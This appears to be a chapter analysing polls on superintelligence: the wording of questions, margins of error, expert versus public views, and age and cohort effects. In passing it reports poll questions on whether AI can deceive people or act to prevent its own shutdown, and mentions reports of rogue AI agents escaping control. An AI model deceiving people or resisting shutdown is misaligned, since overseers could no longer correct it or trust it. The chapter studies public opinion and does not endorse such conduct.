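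Some philosophers and economists avoid this conclusion by denying that future people count, or by holding that a democracy answers only to its present members. If future people do count, somebody has to speak for them, because no one can survey them. Van Parijs suggests an official guardian, whom a government would have to consult before making any decision with large and irreversible effects. The guardian would have no vote, but would influence decisions by presenting expert evidence against the convenient beliefs of living people, such as that a risk is small or that someone will solve the problem later.

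This seems sensible for pensions or nuclear waste, since we can be fairly sure that future people will want solvent governments and clean water. It is much harder to say what the guardian should do about superintelligence, because the decision helps determine who the future people will be. If she speaks only for future humans, she will oppose any successor that might displace them. If she also speaks for the digital minds that might exist instead, there could be trillions of them, and their interests would outweigh those of humans on a simple count. Baum raises the same difficulty about posthumans, who might never exist unless someone gives weight beforehand to their wish to exist. People who disagree about successionism will therefore disagree about the guardian's instructions, and for the same reasons.

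## Opinion polls on building superintelligence

Pollsters often ask Americans about AI, but seldom about superintelligence itself. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute commissioned the most detailed survey on superintelligence so far, which is the source of Tegmark's claim about what 95% of Americans don't want. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October, and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

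Respondents first read two descriptions. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as treating patients, drafting contracts or managing a company's strategy. "Superhuman AI", another name for superintelligence, meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Examples included outmanoeuvring human organisations in business or war, and designing even better AI. Respondents also read that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

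Respondents then chose how companies should develop each kind of AI. For superhuman AI, 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and about 34% would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Bryson Gillette classed these two groups, 64% in total, as "not bought in" to development under current conditions. Another 16% were content with normal business processes or wanted development as quickly as possible, and 16% fell into an ambiguous middle group. For expert-level AI, 57% were not bought in, but only 17% said nobody should ever develop it.

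Most respondents opposed building superintelligence as things stand, but only a minority opposed it outright. The 64% were split between those who wanted a permanent ban and a slightly larger group who wanted a demanding safety test. A government that wanted to follow them would have to choose between the two policies.

The sponsor's summary, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), puts support for the status quo at 5%, the share who chose development "as quickly as possible". But an AI company could reasonably say that it already follows normal business processes, and on that reading support for the status quo is 16%, which is still very low.

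Respondents also rated reasons for and against developing superhuman AI. Some 67% called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to. Oddly, 23% called extinction a bad reason. The scale ran from "very good reason" to "very bad", so some of them may have chosen "very bad" to mean that extinction itself would be very bad.

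### Knowledge of AI and opposition to it

Bryson Gillette also scored respondents out of 16 on their knowledge of what AI can already do. About a quarter got 12 or more right, and 15% got seven or fewer. Among the high scorers, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 65% of the middle group and 48% of the low scorers. The high scorers were also more likely to be "not bought in" (72% versus 49%).

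The test partly measured suspicion of AI. Some questions were about whether AI can deceive people or act to prevent its own shutdown, and fewer than half the respondents got these right. Anyone inclined to believe the worst of AI would have answered them correctly without knowing anything about it. So even if considered judgements deserve more weight than gut reactions, the greater opposition to superintelligence among high scorers may give its opponents less support than it appears to.

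The low scorers were also less likely to rate a reason as good, whether it was for or against building superhuman AI. For example, 54% of them thought that creating abundance was a good reason to build it, compared with 71% of high scorers. Careless answering would also produce this pattern. The high scorers were much more likely to have been to college, which may affect opinions in ways that have nothing to do with AI.

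Self-rated knowledge shows the opposite pattern. Of those who rated their knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development of AI, as did 39% of those who scored low on the test.

### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after reports of rogue AI agents and calls from industry leaders for a slowdown, several organisations polled Americans about the dangers. Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% is not directly comparable with the 64% opposed in the earlier poll, which covered all adults and let them attach conditions.

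Other pollsters asked about human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten it. In a Politico poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it "almost certain". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of voters had told another pollster earlier in the year that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. These figures are compatible, because people can be concerned about a risk, or consider it moderate, without expecting the worst to happen.

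People concerned about survival may be thinking of human misuse of AI rather than AI escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents. Both are reasons for caution, but making a superintelligence obey its owners perfectly would remove only the danger from autonomous AI.

Opinions about what to do depended a good deal on the choices the polls offered. The table also includes a Fox News poll, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), and a poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

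| Source | Date and sample | Choices and results |
|---|---|---|
| Balara (Fox News) | December 2025, registered voters | Careful development to manage risks: about 80%. Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| The Express Tribune (Public First for Politico) | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Pause, because AI is "good enough": 48%. Continue, because of the benefits: 31% |
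| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast: 64%. About right: a quarter. Too slowly: 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026, adults | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated: 30%. Slow down: 47%. Two further options shared the rest |

In Politico's poll, 48% of respondents chose a pause when the only alternative was continued development. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, only 30% wanted to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, although most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

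A majority might prefer slowing down to each of the other options in Quinnipiac's poll, although only 47% chose it. This would follow if the options lie on a line from stopping to hurrying and each respondent likes options less the further they are from their favourite in either direction (Black's condition for avoiding cycles), because the middle respondent is among the 47%. But the poll asked about "powerful AI systems", and someone who wants those slowed might well want superintelligence stopped.

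### How opinion has changed

Opinion was more evenly balanced in June 2018, when the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. Among respondents, 31% supported developing it and 27% opposed doing so. 12% thought the result would be "extremely bad", possibly human extinction.

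The closest comparison in the 2025 poll is with expert-level AI. Under current conditions, 17% of respondents were willing to see it developed and 57% were not. Some of the difference must come from the answer options, since Zhang and Dafoe did not offer "only once it is safe". A cautious person who chose "support" in 2018 might have chosen that option in 2025 without changing her mind.

Questions that pollsters have repeated show the trend better. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 53% in September 2026. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' views of AI had worsened after improving for two years. But the share who told the Pew Research Center (2026) that AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited barely changed, from 50% in June 2025 to 52% a year later.

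Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46% between late 2024 and August 2026. But Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44%, while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. People may take their view of AI from politicians they trust, in which case thousands of respondents may be repeating the opinions of a few politicians. They may also have been judging how the government of the day would use or regulate AI, and the government had changed. About 60% in each party still wanted strict regulation.

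### What the margin of error covers

A margin of error measures how far a result might be from the truth because of who happened to be in the sample. If a pollster draws *n* people at random and a proportion *p* of them give some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 64% in Bryson Gillette's poll, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36/2,000), or about 2.1 percentage points. If the sample was random, the figure for all American adults probably lies between 62% and 66%.

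Real poll samples are less informative than simple random samples of the same size. Pollsters give more weight to respondents from groups that are hard to reach, so the result depends more on a few individuals. For AP-NORC's 2,140 respondents, the formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of 2.1 points, but Labow reports a margin of 2.9, which is what a simple random sample of about 1,140 people would have. Bryson Gillette also weighted its sample, but its stated margin of 2.2 points is what the same formula gives for 2,000 people. If weighting widened its margin as much as it widened AP-NORC's, the true margin would be about three points.

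Small groups have much larger margins of error. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, but only 232 of them lived in Alaska, and its margins for individual states went as high as 9.1 points. Bryson Gillette's poll had about 300 low scorers and about 480 high scorers. By the simple formula, the 31-point gap between them on extinction has a margin of about seven points, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce it.

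The formula also assumes that everyone had a known chance of being asked. Quinnipiac comes fairly close to this by calling landlines and mobile phones at random, as Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) describes for a survey in May. Many other pollsters use people who have signed up to answer questionnaires online. Weighting can correct for too many graduates in such a panel, but it can't correct for members who are unusually comfortable with computers if nobody knows how comfortable everyone else is.

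### Sponsors, introductions and wording

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, and Anthropic sells AI, so each has an interest in what the public appears to think. A sponsor can influence a poll's questions and choose which answers to publicise, and a larger sample does not correct for a loaded question. Respondents may also guess who is paying and answer accordingly, though they don't always guess right. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) reported that people who took its survey seemed to suspect it of a pro-AI bias, but 71% nevertheless gave a negative view of how AI would affect society.

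Bryson Gillette's introduction fairly presented both sides of the controversy. It was less fair in telling respondents that many AI researchers expect expert-level AI to lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, without mentioning researchers who disagree. This does not seem to have persuaded respondents, since few later said the transition would be quick.

Other introductions are more one-sided. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance" to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The examples encourage people to say yes, and the question is only whether AI *could* be used this way, so it is surprising that more people did not say yes. By contrast, the Program for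 Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, first told people that AI had brought new capacities and efficiencies in many fields, and then mentioned concerns about unintended harm and misuse.

Hardly any pollsters ask whether developing AI is morally wrong, the question of most interest to ethics. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of Americans (2026), 49.5% rejected the claim that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, but only 35.6% agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it. These results are consistent, because creating AI could be permissible without being a duty. But campaigners could quote only one of the figures to make the public sound more favourable or more hostile than it is.

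The way a poll describes AI can affect answers even more. In January 2023 Monmouth University described AI to respondents as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9% expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults a similar question without that description, and 48% leaned towards expecting more good than harm. Its question also offered more answer options, and news about AI was changing quickly, so the description cannot explain the whole difference. Support for a pause in AI research varied much less with wording. YouGov found between 58% and 61% in favour with three different wordings, and Rethink Priorities still found 51% in favour after adding that some technology leaders disagreed.

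### AI among other causes of extinction

Responses about extinction risk from AI depend on how the question is framed. When Rethink Priorities asked its American respondents about AI alone, 22% thought it at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. But when they chose the single most likely cause of extinction from a list, only 4% picked AI, putting it behind nuclear war (42%), climate change, asteroids and pandemics (8%).

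Both answers can be sincere, since someone may think AI is fairly likely to cause extinction and nuclear war is even more likely to. The ranking is more useful to a government deciding which danger to deal with first. It is less useful for deciding whether to build superintelligence, because a 5% chance of killing everyone would be a serious objection even if nuclear war were twice as likely to do it.

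Listing possible answers can also prompt people to choose ones they would not have thought of themselves. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things they thought most likely to make humanity extinct within 100 years, without giving them a list. An estimated 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. In a 2023 YouGov poll that let people pick up to three causes from a list, 17% chose AI.

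Rethink Priorities' respondents had no list to choose from, and nearly all gave three causes. YouGov's respondents had a list and seem to have picked about two each. This difference helps to explain why climate change scored higher without a list (58% compared with 38%), and it makes AI's lower score without one (9% compared with 17%) more striking. Perhaps many people do not think of AI until someone mentions it, or they think of it but fear that writing it down would look silly, and a list removes that fear.

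Neither comparison is a proper experiment on wording, because neither gave different versions of one question to random halves of the same sample. Both also predate the alarms of 2026, so AI might rank a good deal higher now, whether or not respondents are given a list.

### Answers without opinions behind them

Some respondents may have no opinion on superintelligence. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse noticed that many Americans' answers to the same policy questions changed from one interview to the next, apparently at random. He concluded that these people were making up answers on the spot, and such answers are now called non-attitudes. One would expect them on a subject like superintelligence. Rethink Priorities warned that its own questions might be eliciting "pseudo-opinions", and Rutgers University researchers found that people's estimates of their knowledge of AI did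 not match what they knew.

Bryson Gillette's poll, which let people support as many approaches to AI development as they liked, shows a sign of this. Among respondents who worked in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development. More than half therefore supported each approach, so some people must have supported both. If people in the industry can do this, people who have never used a chatbot can hardly be expected to be more consistent.

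Even people with a settled opinion on the issue may not consider it important. In the poll Jain reported, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. In 2023, 72% of Rethink Priorities' respondents said they worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life. People who truly expected AI to cause extinction would rank it among their most important issues, unless they thought it was far off or that voting couldn't prevent it.

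An issue can matter to voters without being one of their top two, so the phrase "don't care" in Jain's title is too strong. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* covered a survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen more than any other over the past year. The Institute for Family Studies concluded that many Americans hate AI with a passion that multiple-choice answers don't capture.

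Made-up answers are no evidence of what is right, and it would be strange to treat them as consent or refusal. But they can't easily explain the main result. If most people had ticked boxes at random, their answers would have been spread fairly evenly. In Bryson Gillette's poll, those who rejected superhuman AI under current conditions outnumbered its supporters by four to one. It is uncertain how large the majority is and how long it would last against a determined advertising campaign.

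### The public and the experts

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73% of experts and 23% of the American public are positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 69% and 21% for the economy and 84% and 44% for medical care. The public is more pessimistic even though it expects AI to be used much less. Experts forecast that generative AI will assist with 80% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's estimate was 10%.

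A German study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025), looked at the disagreement in more detail. It surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI. Each participant saw 15 scenarios drawn at random from a set of 71 one-line scenarios, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI will destroy humanity". They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky and how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from −100 to +100.

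| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The public thought the scenarios less likely overall than the experts did, but thought it more likely that AI will destroy humanity and that humans will lose control of it. In judging overall value, experts gave benefits about 3.2 times as much weight as risks, while the public gave benefits about twice as much.

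These comparisons are rough. Each expert rated 15 scenarios, so the expert average for "AI will destroy humanity" rests on only about 25 opinions. Brauner and colleagues recruited experts through their own contacts and by emailing researchers. The experts were typically 36 and male, while the public sample was typically 51 and evenly split between women and men. In the American polls, men and younger people were more favorable toward advanced AI, so age and sex may account for part of the gap. Academics may also think differently from people at the companies that would build a superintelligence.

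AI researchers have a claim to know better than the public whether humans will lose control of AI, although nobody has experience of controlling a superintelligence. But they have no special authority over how to weigh the benefits against the risks, just as a doctor who knows the chance that an operation will kill you has no special authority over whether you should take that chance.

### Other countries

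Most polls about superintelligence are American, though a superintelligence built in the US would affect people everywhere. The few comparable figures on extinction from other countries are similar. Rethink Priorities reports that when the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name likely causes of human extinction without giving them a list, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. Rethink Priorities' own figure for Britain was 9%.

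Attitudes to AI in general vary much more. In 2025 Pew asked its question about AI in daily life in 25 countries. About half of adults in the United States, Italy and Australia were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea and a median of 34% across all 25 countries. An earlier survey of over 10,000 people in eight countries, which Brauner and colleagues cite, found mostly worry in richer countries and more enthusiasm in developing ones. South Korean respondents stressed how useful AI would be.

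Someone who welcomes AI at work may still be horrified by superintelligence, so these surveys do not show whether South Koreans would approve of building it. But given the results, it is risky to assume that they would refuse. The Future of Life Institute wants "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds superintelligence, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. If most Americans said no while most people in India and Nigeria said yes, hoping for better medicine and faster growth, it would be unclear from the condition as written whether anyone should go ahead.

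## Surveys of young people and the effect of age

Pollsters have often asked young people how AI will affect their schoolwork, jobs and friendships, but have asked them very little about superintelligence. Most of the evidence on how views of superintelligence vary with age comes from polls of adults that report answers by age group. These comparisons matter because proposals to give young people more say would make a difference only if young people want something different from their elders.

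### Jobs, school and companionship

The first in-depth poll of American teenagers' concerns about AI appeared in 2024. YouGov, a polling company, and the Center for Youth and AI, an advocacy group whose founders were 17 and 19, surveyed 1,017 people aged 13 to 18. TIME's *What Teenagers Really Think About AI* reports that 80% thought it important for lawmakers to address the risks of AI, compared with 78% for social inequality and 77% for climate change. Still, 57% favoured AI-generated art, film and music. Respondents split almost evenly on whether AI companionship is acceptable, but 68% opposed romantic relationships with AI. Nearly two-thirds took AI into account when planning their careers.

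The 80% is limited evidence of how much AI matters to respondents, because they could call every issue important. Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) reports a survey that made registered voters choose between pairs of issues from a list of 30. They picked AI only 24% of the time, which put it near the bottom of the list. Voters aged 18 to 34 had the same top priorities as everyone else, plus housing.

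Gallup surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026 and compared the results with a similar 2025 survey. The table gives the main changes, as reported in Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence*.

| Response | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes me angry | 22% | 31% |
| AI makes me excited | 36% | 22% |
| AI makes me hopeful | 27% | 18% |
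| AI will help me learn faster | 53% | 46% |
| AI will help me work faster | 66% | 56% |
| AI will help me come up with new ideas | 42% | 31% |

California Insider's *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds* reports that respondents used AI slightly more than the year before, and that 42% said it made them anxious, about the same as in 2025. Among those still at school, 52% thought they would need to know how to use AI in higher education and 48% in their careers. Many of those who are angry about AI presumably expect to keep using it.

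Harvard University's Institute of Politics (IOP) polled 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 in November 2025 for its *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025). Of these, 44% expected AI to take opportunities away from them and 14% expected it to create more, while 41% thought it would make work less meaningful and 14% thought it would make work more meaningful. The poll's headline figure was that 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, but in the full results only 26% called it a major threat (Harvard IOP, 2025).

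Two polls by the research company Generation Lab in the summer of 2026 covered ages 18 to 34. In one, of 1,088 people, 45% thought AI would harm their careers and 10% thought it would help, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reported that in the other, of 1,075 people, 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, although only 3% had lost their own. Dozens of people can know about the same lost job, so the larger figure is compatible with few actual losses. Talev also reported that 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier. This is consistent with Gallup's finding of growing anger, because the 71% would include anyone who was just as uncomfortable in 2025.

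More young people use AI for company than trust it. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in Britain had interacted with an AI companion, but only one in four trusted theirs "completely" or "quite a bit". In Harvard's autumn poll, 52% trusted AI to help with assignments and 18% trusted it for mental health support. Digital Wellness Lab (2026) found that Brazilian teenagers were the most positive about AI and French teenagers the most sceptical, with Americans in between.

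Young people's distrust of AI seems to grow with age. Gallup found that 83% of its adult respondents, compared with 74% of those still at school, thought AI built to finish tasks faster would probably make learning harder. In a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than 15- to 17-year-olds to trust an AI companion's advice, according to Jacaranda FM's *Three quarters of US teens use AI companions despite risks*.

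### Loss of control and extinction

In the 2024 poll of teenagers, 47% were concerned about advanced AI escaping human control, compared with 59% for misinformation and 58% for deepfakes. The 47% figure is nearly all the polling evidence for people under 18. It comes from one question, asked of one sample of Americans two years before the alarms of autumn 2026, and the question was not about extinction or superintelligence.

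There is only a little more evidence on young adults. The autumn Harvard poll had no question about loss of control. The spring 2026 edition, Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), asked 2,018 people about seven possible threats to America and eight possible national crises, but neither list included AI. It also asked them to name, in their own words, the national issue that concerned them most. Too few mentioned AI for it to get its own category, although some categories held only 1% of answers.

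The best comparison across ages comes from YouGov (2026), which asked 1,099 American adults in the spring how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table shows their answers alongside others from the same poll.

| Response | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% | 43% | 48% | 44% |
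| Excited about advances in AI | 22% | 25% | 13% | 5% |
| Trust AI at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions | 38% | 31% | 17% | 11% |
| Conscious AI should have legal rights or protections | 23% | 20% | 10% | 7% |

Concern about extinction hardly varies with age. But the youngest and oldest groups had only 282 and 209 members, so the margin of error on the difference between them is about 11 points after weighting, and the poll could easily have missed a moderate gap. The 16-point gap over rights for conscious AI has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

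In the Yale Youth Poll, voters aged 18 to 34 put less emphasis than voters overall on possible superintelligence and far more on AI's effects on the environment. This fits YouGov's result if young people are roughly as worried about extinction as anyone else but have more complaints that they consider more pressing.

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) found much more startling support for AI rule. In the poll, 41% of likely voters under 40 supported taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI control of most public policy, which is close to what Teslo calls handover. Support was 48% at ages 18 to 24, 53% at 25 to 29 and 27% at 35 to 39. These figures need caution. Rasmussen ran the poll with the website StoppingSocialism.com, and the question opened by telling respondents that many Americans are unhappy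 with their officials and politicians, without mentioning any drawbacks of the proposal.

Other answers in the Rasmussen survey are hard to believe. Among respondents aged 18 to 24, 40% would also give an AI control of all the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war. Yet only 5% of YouGov's respondents under 30 trusted the US military's AI more than its leaders to make decisions about deadly force. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 69% of Gen Z adults (born from 1997 onwards) opposed letting the military use AI even to select targets. Some of Rasmussen's respondents may have been agreeing with whatever they read. Among the 86 who had not finished high school, 70% supported government by AI.

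Pollsters can guard against this with attention checks, questions with an obvious right answer. *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from the AI policy think tank AIPI, weighted respondents partly by whether they passed such checks. But only 215 of its respondents were aged 18 to 34, so the margin of error for that group is about nine points.

### How many young adults want superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll is more informative, because it described superhuman AI before asking whether anyone should build it. Bryson Gillette reported the age make-up of each opinion group, but not the share of each age group in favour. People aged 18 to 34 made up 39% of the 16% who favoured development under current conditions, which does not mean that 39% of young adults were in favour.

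Bayes' rule converts one kind of share into the other:

P(in favour | young) = P(young | in favour) × P(in favour) / P(young)

People aged 18 to 34 are about 29% of American adults. If the weighted sample matched that share, about 22% of young adults were in favour (0.39 × 0.16 / 0.29 = 0.215), compared with about 14% of older adults (0.61 × 0.16 / 0.71 = 0.137).

Of 2,000 respondents, 320 were in favour, including about 125 young adults. The sample contained about 580 young adults, so about 22% of them were in favour. Assuming that young adults made up 28% or 30% of the population, instead of 29%, changes this estimate by less than a percentage point. Support was eight points higher among young adults than among the rest, with a margin of error of about four points, so the gap is probably real, though it may not be due to age itself. Two-thirds of the supporters were men, and 22% worked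 in tech.

Of those surveyed, 64% rejected development under current conditions. People aged 55 and over made up 45% of this group, but are about 38% of American adults. The same method puts opposition at about 76% among people aged 55 and over and 57% among younger adults, a majority of both groups.

These figures bear on whether young people's views should count for more. If everyone under 35 had two votes and everyone else had one, support for building superhuman AI under current conditions would rise from 16% to about 17%. This small increase is evidence against the hope that giving young people more power would stop superintelligence.

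### Age, period and cohort effects

A real difference between the views of young and old people can be an age effect, which comes from how old they are, or a cohort effect, which comes from when they were born. A period effect comes from when researchers ask the question, and it can shift the views of every age group at once.

Among people under 30, 23% would give legal rights to conscious AI, compared with 7% of those over 64. If this is a cohort effect, people who grew up talking to chatbots may keep their sympathy for life, and support will rise as older generations die. If it is an age effect, today's young people will lose their sympathy as they grow older, and support will stay roughly the same. People who argue that young people's views deserve extra weight because they are the views of the future are assuming a cohort effect.

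A single survey cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of birth year, because people of the same age were all born at about the same time. In a 2026 survey, the 20-year-olds were born around 2006 and the 70-year-olds around 1956, so a difference in their views could be due to age, birth year or both.

Repeating the survey does not fully separate the effects of age, year of birth and year of survey. If hostility to AI rises by one point a year in every age group, and the age groups never differ from one another, the cause could be a period effect of one point a year. The same figures would appear without any period effect if hostility rose by one point with each year of age and by one point with each later year of birth. Within any one survey, a person who is a year older was also born a year earlier, so the two effects cancel. In the next year's survey, people of a given age were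 born a year later, so their hostility is one point higher.

More generally, if opinion changes by *a* points per year of age, *p* per calendar year and *c* per year of birth, then adding any number to both *a* and *c* and subtracting it from *p* leaves every prediction the same. No amount of data can show which version is right, so researchers have to assume something, for example that ageing makes no difference between 30 and 50.

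Sudden changes are easier to interpret. The share of young Americans who told Gallup that AI made them angry rose by nine percentage points in a year. This was almost certainly a period effect. Both surveys covered people born in nearly the same years, so cohort differences can explain very little of the rise, and one year of ageing is unlikely to have made so many more people angry.

To separate the slower effects, researchers would have to ask adults of all ages the same question for decades. The Quinnipiac poll could become such a survey, since it reports answers by generation and has repeated some of its questions. Harvard's youth poll has run since 2000, but it includes no one over 29, and it dropped its AI questions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

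Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of 1,241 American adults who were interviewed in both early spring and summer 2026. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose by about 12 points in those few months. Because the same people answered both times, the rise shows that people changed their minds, whereas a rise between two fresh samples could come from a difference in who was interviewed. The panel's two answers on whether AI would be good or bad for the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 none. That is too high for most of the answers to have been made up on the spot. But a few months is far too short to learn anything about ageing.

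### Why the young use AI more and like it less

In the summer wave of that panel, 47% of people aged 18 to 29 expected AI's impact on the US over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. The gap does not appear in every poll. YouGov found that 44% of each group expected bad effects on society, and Quinnipiac University Poll found similar levels of concern among Gen Z (78%) and baby boomers (82%). The gap is surprising where it does appear, because young people also use AI more.

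In the panel, people who used AI more were less likely to expect a negative impact. Of those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected one, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. This is rough evidence against the idea that familiarity with AI makes people more negative about it. The last column of the table shows how negative each age group would be if its views depended only on how much it used AI.

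| Age | Heavy users | Expected a negative impact | Predicted from use alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 37% | 47% | 38% |
| 30–49 | 46% | 42% | 37% |
| 50–64 | 29% | 40% | 40% |
| 65+ | 21% | 30% | 42% |

Judging by use alone, young people should be slightly less negative about AI than older people, so use makes the age gap harder to explain. People who dislike AI may avoid it, in which case the link between use and approval is weak evidence of how using AI affects anyone's views. But Gallup's heaviest young users also became angrier and less hopeful between 2025 and 2026, so heavy use does not prevent attitudes from worsening.

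Economic prospects better explain young people's negative views of AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of Gen Z expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, suspects that the anger comes largely from students who have paid for a degree and now see AI disrupting their industry. This can't be the full explanation. Among people with jobs in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring wave, about a third of those under 30 worried about losing work to AI, compared with nearly half of those aged 30 to 49, even though the older group was less negative about AI overall. Some younger workers may not mind losing their current jobs but still fear for the careers they hope to have. In Harvard's autumn poll, young people without degrees were much worse off financially than graduates, yet slightly fewer of them expected AI to reduce their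 opportunities.

The biggest gap between young and old in the Annenberg surveys was over the environment, where 67% of people under 30 expected AI to do harm, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. On jobs, the figures were 69% and 50%.

Distrust of institutions may account for more of the pattern. In spring 2026, only 15% of young Americans trusted the federal government to do the right thing all or most of the time. Selker (2026), in *Just 13% of youth feel America is headed in the right direction*, calls this the lowest level in more than 25 years of Harvard's polling. Half agreed that people like them have no say in what the government does, 15 points more than in 2017. Distrust of companies is just as widespread. When Generation Lab asked 18- to 34-year-olds about nine leading figures in AI, between 65% and 81% distrusted each of them. Many respondents likely had no specific view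 of Microsoft's Satya Nadella, for example, so the answers probably express distrust of technology executives in general.

Distrust of institutions would explain why young people think better of AI systems but worse of how they are being used. They are more willing than older people to trust AI with ethical decisions, but also more opposed to its use by the state. In the Quinnipiac poll, 58% of Gen Z opposed military surveillance with AI, compared with 36% of baby boomers. A proper test of this explanation would compare people of the same age who do and don't trust institutions. Harvard's autumn poll asked about both AI and institutions, so its data might allow that comparison.

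Fiction is the least promising explanation, although none of these polls has published results broken down by what respondents watch or read. Most films about AI show machines turning on their makers. If films were responsible, young people should differ noticeably from older people in their fear of extinction and rogue AI, but they differ least on those subjects.

### Surveying people under 18

American researchers who want to study minors generally need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement, although an ethics board can waive the parent's permission. The questionnaire for Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) opens with a consent page that tells teenagers they may withdraw at any time and gives a number that "you or your parent" can call. Requiring permission tends to exclude children whose parents pay little attention to such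 requests. It can also affect the answers, because a 14-year-old whose mother has just approved the survey, and may be in the room, has a reason not to mention an AI girlfriend. Teenagers have less to hide about superintelligence, but they may ask a parent what the question means and hear the parent's opinion along with the explanation.

Children may also understand a question differently from the person who wrote it. The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* reports that 46% of American teenagers who used chatbots daily said they thought of theirs as a real person. Some may believe that there is someone there, which is a mistaken or at least controversial belief about digital minds. Others may have no particular belief about digital minds and only mean that they talk to the chatbot as they would to a friend. Researchers can check how children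 understand a question by asking a few of them to explain it in their own words before using it. This would be even more necessary for a question about superintelligence, since the description that Bryson Gillette gave to adults, which mentioned "cognitive tasks" and global shipping logistics, would be too difficult for many 13-year-olds.

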